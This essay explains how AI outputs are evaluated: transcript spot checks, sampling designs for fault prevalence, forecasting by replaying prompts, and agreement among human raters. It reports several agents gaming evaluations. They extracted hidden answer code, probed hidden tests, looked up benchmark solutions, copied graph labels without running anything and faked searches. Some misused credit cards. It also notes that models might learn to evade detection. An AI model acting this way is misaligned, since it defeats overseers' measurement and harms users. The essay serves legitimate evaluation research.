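Several findings from 2025 and 2026 changed the meaning of a published score. One helped raise Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), running the model with different software raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting faults in the benchmark raised it to 95%. Kapoor's team checked the model's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked all of them correct. They removed a ninth task because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who first noticed the errors, may have read many more transcripts, but the post doesn't give a number.

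The benchmark's designers had run each task three times themselves before release, but grading errors were hard to see because the best agents then scored around 20% and most failures were real. As agents improved, grading errors made up more of the remaining failures, and some agents solved tasks by correct methods that the designers hadn't expected. A few transcripts of a strong agent's failures can therefore reveal more about a benchmark than many transcripts of a weak agent's failures.

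Mohl and colleagues found errors in the other direction in easier versions of the same benchmark. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. The agent opened the code that draws the graph and copied the labels without running anything, so a grader that checked only the labels would have marked the answer correct. People did 742 reviews for the final test, many of them on transcripts that a language model had already flagged. People reading transcripts at random would probably have missed some of the flaws that were found.

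Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. They first looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Language models then judged whether the failures were deserved, and people checked each suspect task by hand. They found flaws in half of the 50 tasks, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, though some rise was inevitable because agents had tended to fail those tasks. Across this and other benchmarks, the researchers closely read hundreds of transcripts.

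In June 2026, the treatment of cheating changed a result even more. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it had put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

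METR doesn't state in its post how many transcripts people read or how it detected the cheating. In 2025, METR used suspicious scores and a second model to pick out runs, which staff then read, but it doesn't confirm in the post that it did so again. Without these details, an outsider can't estimate how many cheating attempts went unnoticed, and any that did would have counted as successes in the 11-hour figure.

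### How a spot check can mislead

The result of a spot check depends heavily on the checker. She decides where to look, and her idea of a fault may differ from a colleague's. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, two participants had the same rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore #Nike entirely and the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Professional evaluators also have to decide what counts as a fault. METR found agents trying to read the answers to a programming contest from a file that didn't contain any, and counted this as cheating, but acknowledged that the case was unclear.

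People also draw broad conclusions from very few outputs. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people new to writing prompts abandoned potentially good ones after a single failure, even though they had a tool for testing them systematically. In another study they cite, experienced developers also seemed to over-generalise from a few outputs.

Repeating a spot check may give a different result. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a second checker will probably open other transcripts. This makes spot checks a poor way to compare two versions of a model, unless the checker saves her prompts and runs them all on both versions. Findings about a particular flaw are easier to confirm. After Kirgis and colleagues finished with the airline test, they discovered that another team had already reported many of the same problems.

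Reports of spot checks usually include only the outputs that someone thought worth reporting. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a critic who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure to publish. A company that wants to show off the same model can easily find 20 good answers. Both can be honest about every output they show. Readers could judge such reports better if they knew how many outputs were tried, or could read the full transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a programming benchmark whose organisers had published the agents' transcripts. When someone discovered that agents could look up solutions in a project's history, others could check the transcripts to see how much this had affected the rankings. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts might at least disclose how they reviewed them.

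A spot check that finds no faults can give false reassurance. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain a fault, a reader who opens 50 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none. At a million conversations a day, that fault rate means 10,000 faulty conversations daily. If the reader chooses the transcripts herself, nobody can calculate her chance of missing the fault. Seeing less misbehaviour can also be a bad sign. METR took some comfort that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

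### Faults that nobody has named

Despite these weaknesses, spot checks are useful because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can measure it. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to help inspect the records of 21,730 agent runs. They found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards while booking flights. A rubric that covered only whether the agent had booked the right flight would not have recorded the credit card misuse.

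Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that reading would still be necessary even with better tests. Designers can close the loopholes they know about, but they can't foresee every shortcut a more capable agent will find.

This strongly supports reading without a fixed list of faults, but it gives weaker support for letting the checker choose what to read. Someone who reads randomly chosen transcripts and writes free notes can also discover something new, perhaps where no expert thought to look. *AI Evals* recommends searching deliberately for rare faults but keeping some random transcripts in every batch.

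## How does systematic sampling measure how often a fault occurs?

Once a team has noticed a fault, it can find out how common the fault is by drawing a random sample of outputs and counting how many have it. Suppose a bank employee reads a few transcripts and sees the bank's chatbot quote the wrong fee for a foreign payment. The bank wants to know how often this happens.

Reviewers have to decide exactly what to count and report it with the result, because a percentage means little without it. The population might be every reply the chatbot sent in September, or only its replies about fees. The unit might be a reply, a conversation or a user, and the choice changes the result a lot. If 1% of replies contain a fault and faults occur independently, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one, and 95% of people who receive 300 replies will get at least one. In practice, faults cluster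 in some conversations, so the last two figures would be lower.

The bank then needs a sampling frame. Its stored logs are the obvious choice, though they may lack conversations that customers deleted. A program draws 1,000 of the 2 million replies at random, so each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. Reviewers label all 1,000 using a fixed definition of the fault. They shouldn't swap a confusing transcript for an easier one, because confusing conversations may well contain more faults. If a reviewer can't judge a reply, perhaps because it is in Polish, the bank should pass it to someone who can or report it as unjudged.

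If 20 of the 1,000 replies quote a wrong fee, the estimated prevalence is 2%, or about 40,000 replies over the month. (Reviewers' own mistakes can shift this figure, and correcting for them is a separate step.)

### Taking every k-th output

In a simple random sample, every possible set of 1,000 replies is equally likely. The bank could instead pick a random starting point among the first 2,000 replies and take every 2,000th reply from there. Statisticians often reserve the name "systematic sampling" for this design. Each reply still has a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. If the log is chronological, the sample also spreads evenly over the month, whereas a simple random sample might by chance take too many replies from one weekend.

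Taking every k-th output can produce a very unrepresentative sample when the log has a pattern that repeats at an interval that divides evenly into k. Suppose the bank is testing two versions of its chatbot and assigns replies to them alternately. Every 2,000th reply then comes from the same version, and the sample leaves out the other entirely. The random start makes either version equally likely to be sampled, so the estimate would be right on average over many samples, but the bank has only one sample.

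Systematic sampling also makes it harder to tell how uncertain the result is. A single starting point determines the whole sample, so nothing in the sample shows how much the result would have differed with another start. Analysts usually calculate the error as if they had drawn at random, which works well if the order of the log is unrelated to the fault. A more careful design uses ten random starts and takes every 20,000th reply from each, so that the spread among the ten results indicates the uncertainty. Shuffling the log first solves both problems, since it turns the design into simple random sampling.

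### How far off the estimate may be

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. For a prevalence *p* and a simple random sample of *n* outputs, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the bank, this gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true prevalence in 95% of repeated samples. The usual approximation extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 1.1% to 2.9%.

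That shortcut is unreliable when faults are few. For 2 faults in 200 replies, it gives a range from −0.4% to 2.4%, but a prevalence can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 3.6%. For the bank's 20 faults in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 1.3% to 3.1%, which extends further above the 2% estimate than below it.

Population size hardly affects precision unless the sample includes a large part of the population. For a sample of *n* from *N* outputs, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the squared standard error by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). This correction is 0.9995 for 200 labels from one of their collections, which has 415,416 items. For 200 from a collection of 1,255, it is 0.84, which reduces the standard error by only 8%. The bank would therefore get almost the same precision from its 1,000 readings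 whether it had 2 million replies or 200 million.

When reviewers find no faults at all, the shortcut gives a standard error of zero, as if the bank were certain that its chatbot never errs. The "rule of three" gives a sensible upper limit instead. As in the earlier calculation for spot checks, the chance of *n* clean outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

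upper limit = 3 / *n*

No faults in 300 outputs therefore puts the 95% upper limit near 1%, and none in 3,000 puts it near 0.1%.

Detecting a fault takes far fewer readings than measuring how often it occurs. Suppose a team wants a standard error no larger than a quarter of the prevalence, *p*. This is still rather imprecise, since the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to one and a half times the estimate. Solving the standard error formula for the number of readings, *n*, gives 16(1 − *p*)/*p*. A fault in 10% of outputs needs 144 readings, one in 1% needs about 1,600, and one in 0.1% needs about 16,000. Each sample would contain roughly 16 faulty outputs, so almost all the extra readings for a rarer fault are of sound outputs.

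### Reading more where faults are likely

A team can save some of that work if it has a rough idea of where the faults are. In stratified sampling, the team divides the frame into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the frame when combining them.

Suppose an automatic filter flags 2% of a chatbot's traffic. The fault occurs in 4% of the flagged replies and in 0.02% of the others, so its overall prevalence is

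0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.02% = 0.0996%

or about one in a thousand. The team can afford 1,000 readings. The squared standard error of the combined estimate is the sum over the groups of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *W* is the group's share of traffic, *p* its fault rate and *n* the number of readings from it.

| Design | Flagged replies read | Unflagged replies read | Standard error, percentage points |
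|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 980 | 0.100 |
| Stratified, in proportion to traffic | 20 | 980 | 0.098 |
| Stratified, even split | 500 | 500 | 0.064 |
| Stratified, optimal split | 220 | 780 | 0.056 |

The optimal split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group readings in proportion to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A simple random sample would need about 3,150 readings to be as precise.

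The best plan puts 78% of the readings in the unflagged group, where replies almost never contain the fault. The flagged group contains 80% of all the faults, but it is small enough that a few hundred readings measure it well. The unflagged group is 49 times larger, so a small error in its fault rate has a large effect on the total. Even under the optimal split, 78% of the squared standard error comes from the unflagged group.

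The team's estimate will also move in larger jumps than a standard error of 0.056 suggests. There is an 86% chance that the 780 unflagged readings will contain no fault, and the estimate will then probably be close to 0.08%. By the rule of three, though, up to 0.38% of unflagged replies could still be faulty, nearly four times the true overall prevalence. If one fault does turn up among the 780, it adds 0.13 percentage points to the estimate, more than doubling it. A team that reads only flagged replies avoids this problem but learns nothing about the faults its filter misses.

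The optimal split, known as Neyman allocation, depends on the fault rates in each group, which the team doesn't yet know. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call it generally infeasible in practice and divide labels in proportion to group size. In the example above, a proportional split barely improves on simple random sampling, while an even split achieves most of the possible gain and also requires no knowledge of the fault rates. A team could also use rates from an earlier month, since a rough guess is enough to get close to the optimum.

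### Giving each output its own chance of selection

Importance sampling extends the same idea to single outputs. A score estimates how likely each output is to be faulty, and outputs with higher scores have a higher chance of selection. The sample will contain too many faults, so the analyst weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) × sum of (1/*π*) over the faulty outputs in the sample

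where *N* is the number of outputs in the frame and *π* is the chance that a given output had of entering the sample.

Suppose a sampling frame holds a million conversations. The 5,000 with high scores each have a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and the others each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Reviewers read about 1,500 conversations and find 60 faulty ones with high scores and one with a low score. Each faulty conversation is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the 60 count as 600 and the low-scoring one counts as 1,000. The estimated prevalence is therefore 1,600 in a million, or 0.16%. Without the weights, the team would report about 4%.

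In this example, one low-scoring conversation counts for more than the other 60 together, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes it. Weighting also cannot make up for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, at Amazon, stratify importance sampling to make it more stable. They divide the items into groups, give each group labels in proportion to its size, and favour high-scoring items within each group. They tested this on six datasets whose correct labels were all known, so they could simulate hundreds of labelling exercises and compare each design's average squared error with that of simple random sampling. In the table, a value of 2 means simple random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

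| Dataset and number of labels | Classifier's error rate | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Private industrial data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private industrial data, 2,500 | 0.44% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

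The gains were largest where errors were rarest, which is where a team most needs them. On the breast cancer data, the score was a poor guide, and importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, but grouping the items first made it do better than random sampling. With 2,500 labels from the industrial data, importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combined method, though the difference was well within the uncertainty of the simulation. On the handwritten digits, a method that updates its scores as labels come in did better than the combined method, at 10.31 with 100 labels, but it requires reviewers to work in rounds.

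Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also prove when the combined method will outperform each of its parts. The conditions depend on how errors vary within and between the groups, so a team couldn't check them without the labelling it is trying to reduce. The experiments used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories and give each decision a confidence score. A chatbot's reply doesn't come with a score for a fault such as "quotes the wrong fee", so a filter or a model judge would have to supply one.

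### Finding faults or estimating their rate

A sample that is good for finding faults may be bad for measuring how often they occur. Asgari and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing which items to label, using 17 language models that others had trained to classify computer code. They allowed 200 labels per trial, repeated each trial 30 times, and recorded how many failures each method found and the error in its estimate of the model's accuracy.

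In a task that involved deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, simple random sampling typically found about 41 failures in 200 labels and misjudged the model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A design that strongly favoured suspicious items found about 97 failures, but its error was 9.4 points. Asgari and colleagues weighted the results for unequal chances of selection, but a few heavily weighted items can still distort the estimate. The most reliable designs for estimation divided the items into groups by score and sampled at random within each group. With the same score, one of these designs had an error of 2.1 points but found only about 40 failures, no more than random sampling.

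Some designs did well at both finding failures and estimating their rate on this task. One selected items at regular intervals along a list, with longer intervals among the less suspicious items. It found about 58 failures and had an error of 1.9 points. But when the task was to spot code that would be hard to maintain, the same design and suspicion score gave an error of 9.3 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling. A design that works for one kind of fault may not work for another.

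Failures were common in these tests, at around a fifth of the random sample in the first task, so the results are weak evidence about faults that occur once in a thousand outputs. The study also left out models that generate code, because the scores it used can't be applied directly to longer outputs.

Developers use such methods to choose conversations for review. OpenAI describes a tool called LASER, which combines classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data" for safety evaluation. Conversations selected this way may contain many faults, but the team can use them to estimate how often faults occur overall only if it knows each conversation's chance of selection.

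### Many conversations from the same users

The formulas so far assume that each reading provides independent information. Conversations from the same user often don't, because people tend to ask similar things and run into the same faults. If a team reads *m* conversations from each user, and the correlation between faults in one user's conversations is *ρ*, then

effective sample size = number of conversations / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

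If conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, a sample of ten conversations from each of 100 users gives about as much information as 357 independent conversations (1,000/2.8). The standard error is 1.7 times what the formula for independent samples gives. If none of the 1,000 conversations has a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate is around 0.8% instead of 0.3%. A hundred conversations from each of ten users would give only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

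Drawing conversations directly from the full list is usually simpler than reading one conversation from each of 1,000 users. Each conversation has the same chance of selection, and on a large service, two draws will rarely land on the same user. If the team instead gives every user the same chance of selection, someone who had 200 conversations counts no more than someone who had one. To estimate the share of conversations with a fault, the team then has to weight each reading by the number of conversations that user had.

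### Counting views on social media

Social media companies have people label random samples to measure how often users see posts that break their rules. Meta samples views of content, has reviewers label what appeared, and publishes the estimated share of views that showed a violation. YouTube publishes a similar figure, called the violative view rate.

Both companies count views because a few posts can account for much of what people see. Suppose 10 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a prevalence of 0.1%. If one of those ten gets a million of the site's 10 million views, at least 10% of views are of posts that break the rules. A random sample of posts would probably miss that post, which would appear many times in a random sample of views.

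Most chatbot replies have one reader, so counting replies and counting views give nearly the same result. The results differ when a safety filter blocks some replies before the user sees them. The fault rate among delivered replies then depends on both the model and the filter, so improving the filter will lower it even if the model hasn't changed. Measuring the model alone requires sampling everything it wrote, including the blocked replies.

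### Replaying old prompts through a new model

Sampling live traffic has an obvious drawback, which is that users have already received the faulty replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to estimate fault rates before a model's release. They work at OpenAI and used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The procedure has four steps:

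1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Label the new replies and use the share with each fault as a forecast.

After release, the team labels a sample of real traffic in the same way to check the forecast. Because the team samples individual messages, a conversation with 50 messages is 50 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. A language model with fixed instructions assigned the labels because the project covered about 1.3 million conversations, but the sampling would work the same way with human reviewers.

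OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. With an error of that size, a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast to occur 15 times, or about 7. The method also correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common for 12 of the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right.

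The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which kept the model and the mix of prompts the same as in real use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from an imperfect copy of the working environment, including the tools available to the model. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

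Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same fault rates as GPT-5.2 took far less work than replaying and predicted the rates about as well overall. The researchers compared the two methods on 20 kinds of fault. Replaying was closer for 11 of the 20, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replaying was closer for 8. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on faults chosen because they changed.

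Replaying can also reveal faults that nobody has named. A later check of earlier releases showed that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of fault. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one type at 0.0004%, but the researchers claimed only that no new type reached 0.0029%. They assumed that the search would reliably detect a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. The higher figure is more believable, though it still depends on the search detecting every type that appears at least ten times.

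### Changing traffic and missing traffic

A sample measures how often a fault occurred only for the period it came from. Fault rates can change without any change to the model, for instance when students return to school and start asking for help with essays. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A company that compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily attribute to the new model a change that would have happened anyway. An A/B test avoids this because both versions run at the same time.

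A rise in the measured fault rate can be due to chance. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 replies in each of two months, and the share with a fault rises from 1% to 1.5%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the rise. With 4,000 replies a month, the same rise would be about two standard errors, which is still only moderate evidence of a real increase. For the months to be comparable, the reviewers would also need to use the same definition of the fault in both, or relabel the older replies using the new definition.

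Gaps in the frame are harder to deal with because a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's traffic is missing from the logs, and reviewers find a fault in 0.1% of the rest. The overall prevalence is 0.07% if the missing traffic has no faults, but 0.37% if 1% of it is faulty. The replay study left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files, among other things, so its rates apply best to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

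Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well fault rates can be estimated from a sampling frame that is both old and incomplete. Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, so they replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors shared their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, 95% of the estimated fault rates for five recent OpenAI models were within a factor of 11 of the company's own estimates. Estimates this accurate can distinguish common faults from very rare ones, but they can't show whether a fault's rate has doubled.

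For six kinds of fault linked to agents' work, such as lying about the use of tools, the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. This is probably because short chats from 2023 contain few requests for such work. Recent private logs can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a new model can do things that the old one couldn't, people will ask it for things that don't appear in the old logs.

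## How consistent are human raters, and are specialists better than crowd workers?

A random sample can show how common a fault is only if reviewers label the outputs consistently. Suppose the bank asks a second reviewer to check the same 1,000 replies for wrong fees. She flags 20, as the first reviewer did, so both report a prevalence of 2%. But they have only 10 flagged replies in common.

The matching totals don't show this disagreement. To detect it, a team needs at least two people to label some of the same outputs independently. Researchers usually summarise how well the labels agree with Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation.

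### How the agreement statistics work

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs that both reviewers labelled the same way. At the bank, both flagged 10 replies and both passed 970, so they agreed on 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 replies at random would also agree on most replies, because they would both pass almost all of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

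kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer flags 2% of replies and passes 98%. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the replies and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, for a chance agreement of 0.9608. Therefore

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 are commonly called "moderate", but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

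For scores on a scale, researchers use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two raters' scores are close but not identical. On a four-point scale, a one-point difference gets two-thirds of full credit with linear weights and eight-ninths with quadratic weights. Weighted kappas from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same weights.

Kappa suits two raters who label the same outputs, but in crowd work hundreds of people may label a few outputs each. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters and for missing labels:

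alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels that different raters gave to the same output. The expected disagreement is the average over pairs drawn from the whole pool of labels, regardless of output. For the bank, these are 0.02 and about 0.039, so alpha is also 0.49.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It divides the variation in scores by source, and for a single rater it is

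ICC = *V*(outputs) / (*V*(outputs) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest))

where *V* stands for variance. The first term is variation between outputs that the raters perceive in common. The second comes from some raters being stricter than others across the board. The third is everything else, including a rater's lapses of attention and her personal reactions to particular outputs.

### Rare faults and uniformly high scores

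Kappa depends on both how good the reviewers are and how common the fault is. In the table, two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty replies and pass 99% of sound ones, making their mistakes independently of each other.

| Prevalence of the fault | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.06 |

Kappa is low for rare faults even though the reviewers are equally skilled in every row, so a low value for such a fault is poor evidence that they are careless. It does mean that one person's flags need checking, because when only one reply in a thousand is faulty, about 93% of each reviewer's flags are false alarms, and the two reviewers' false alarms mostly land on different replies.

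Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which corrects for much less chance agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. The bank's two reviewers have an AC1 of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.49 on the same labels. Neither number tells a reader much without the counts behind it. The most useful fact here may be that each reviewer passed half of the replies the other flagged.

Uniformly high scores lower the ICC in a similar way. Suppose disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.25. If the outputs vary widely in quality, with a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If all the outputs are good and their variance is 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.29, although the raters disagree as much as before.

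This probably happened in *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), which compared ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 on questions about recovery after childbirth. Three experts, each with more than 15 years of experience, scored the answers from 1 to 5. In the first stage, each model answered 30 standard questions three times. The answers were mostly good, and the median of the three experts' correctness scores was 4 for all 90 of ChatGPT's answers. The ICC for the experts' average was only 0.435 for correctness and 0.406 for safety. In the second stage, the same experts scored answers to real questions from 120 women. The ICC rose to 0.895 for both correctness and safety, and was 0.934 for completeness.

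Zhao and colleagues attribute the low first-stage figures to experts having to make fine distinctions between answers that were all fairly good. The second-stage figures may overstate how much the experts agreed. ChatGPT's final scores for completeness averaged 4.68, while DeepSeek's were always 3, and this gap accounts for about 86% of the variation in those scores. The experts clearly agreed that ChatGPT gave fuller answers, but they might still have disagreed about which of two ChatGPT answers was fuller.

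Poor agreement also weakens the comparison between models. DeepSeek's safety score in the first stage was higher by a statistically significant margin, 4.48 to 4.24. But the significance test accounts only for chance variation between answers, and three other experts might have had a different idea of safety. The researchers treat first-stage results that had poor agreement as exploratory.

### What averaging can and can't fix

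If raters' errors are independent, they partly cancel when a team averages several scores. For *k* raters, the reliability of the average is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one rater. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, give a clear example. They put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, and five clinicians scored all 252 answers. For empathy, the reliability of a single clinician was 0.552. The formula gives 5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 0.860 for the average of five, which is the figure the researchers report.

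| Number of raters | Empathy, kidney disease answers | Safety, first-stage childbirth answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first few extra raters improve reliability most, but when a single rater's reliability is very low, averaging requires many raters to work well. It would take about 27 experts like those in the childbirth study to judge the safety of its standard answers as reliably as five clinicians judged empathy in the kidney study.

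A more detailed form can give equally reliable ratings with fewer raters. The clinicians in the kidney study also used a 20-item checklist for patient information, and a single clinician's total on it had a reliability of 0.855, almost the same as that of five clinicians' average rating for empathy. Adding up twenty small judgements lets some of one rater's errors cancel out. The checklist also covers things that are easier to see than empathy, so we can't tell from these two figures how much its length matters.

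Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Suppose every clinician scores warm-sounding answers half a point too high, and each also makes personal errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging the scores of five clinicians reduces that standard deviation to about 0.36 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.08, but the half-point bias remains. It doesn't show up as disagreement, and it may even raise the ICC, because the formula counts a bias that all raters share as a real difference between the outputs.

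In the kidney study, this matters most for empathy. Yu and colleagues had clinicians score the wording of the answers, and no patients took part. The average of 0.860 means another five similar clinicians would probably give similar scores, but patients might score the answers differently.

Majority voting also tends to miss faults that are hard to spot. If each of five reviewers independently has an 80% chance of noticing a fault, at least three will notice it 94% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance, a majority will notice it just 16% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer would do. Sending an output for a second look whenever anyone flags it would catch the same fault 83% of the time, but would also produce more false alarms.

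### Crowd workers and specialists

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists with crowd workers directly. Three communication experts and a varying number of crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They rated the conversations on 21 components of empathy from four existing or new rating schemes.

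The experts were more consistent than the crowd workers, but how well they agreed with each other varied by component. Their median weighted kappa was 0.58, with a range of 0.11 to 0.84. Experts agreed best when they could point to something in the text. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether the supporter explored the other person's experience, but only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of that experience.

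Crowd workers disagreed with experts on more than just the vague questions. Across the 21 components, the correlation between how well experts agreed with each other and how well the crowd agreed with the experts was only 0.17. It should have been higher if crowd workers had struggled only with the questions that experts also found hard.

Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons. Crowd workers tend not to read long instructions, so adding detail may not help. And when asked to write a comforting message, most people produce one that is only moderately empathic by expert standards, so they may not recognise a better one.

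The second reason depends on whose judgment is the standard. Under one of the schemes, raters judged how far a reply would make the other person feel "understood" or "accepted". Communication experts share training and vocabulary, which would help them agree whether or not they could predict how the person felt. The best check would be to ask the person. Until someone does, agreement among experts is good evidence that they apply the scheme consistently, but weaker evidence that they judge the person's feelings correctly.

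For some qualities there's no obvious specialist to ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots support "human agency", defined as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting. Language models scored the answers, and 468 people scored a subset for comparison. One test covers how a chatbot responds when a user asks it to be a romantic partner. Its rubric treats agreeing as bad for the user's agency, but the researchers acknowledge that others would dispute this. A psychologist could comment on the likely effects of such a relationship, but no profession has the authority to decide whether an adult should be free to want one.

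### How far specialists disagree

Even on technical questions, specialists may agree much less than their reputation suggests. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, had three cancer doctors judge the answers of five AI systems to 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The doctors didn't know which system had written which answer. On a four-point scale for accuracy, their average weighted kappa ranged from 0.71 for a chatbot called Myelo down to 0.04 for HopeAI, the system with the highest scores. (HopeAI's developer is among the authors' affiliations.)

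Zhai and colleagues attribute the low figure to high scores. Most of HopeAI's answers scored 3 or 4, and one doctor was stricter than the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because two doctors' accuracy scores were at least two points apart on 16 of 50 questions for HopeAI and four for Myelo, and bunched scores don't inflate that count. Gaps this large are more than fine distinctions, since one doctor could call an answer completely accurate while another called it partly accurate or worse.

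The doctors also marked whether each answer contained fabricated or unsupported information. Zhai and colleagues describe these judgements as "highly concordant" and report an AC1 of 0.86. According to counts reconstructed from their percentages, the three doctors made 750 judgements on 250 answers and reported a fabrication 48 times. Those reports covered 45 answers. Two doctors agreed on a fabrication in three answers, and all three never did. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, is almost exactly zero when calculated from these counts.

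The doctors agreed that fabrications were rare but disagreed about which answers contained them. Each doctor may have caught real errors that the others missed, in which case the true rate was higher than any one of them found. Or most of the reports may have been false alarms. Someone would have to check the 45 answers against the medical literature to find out.

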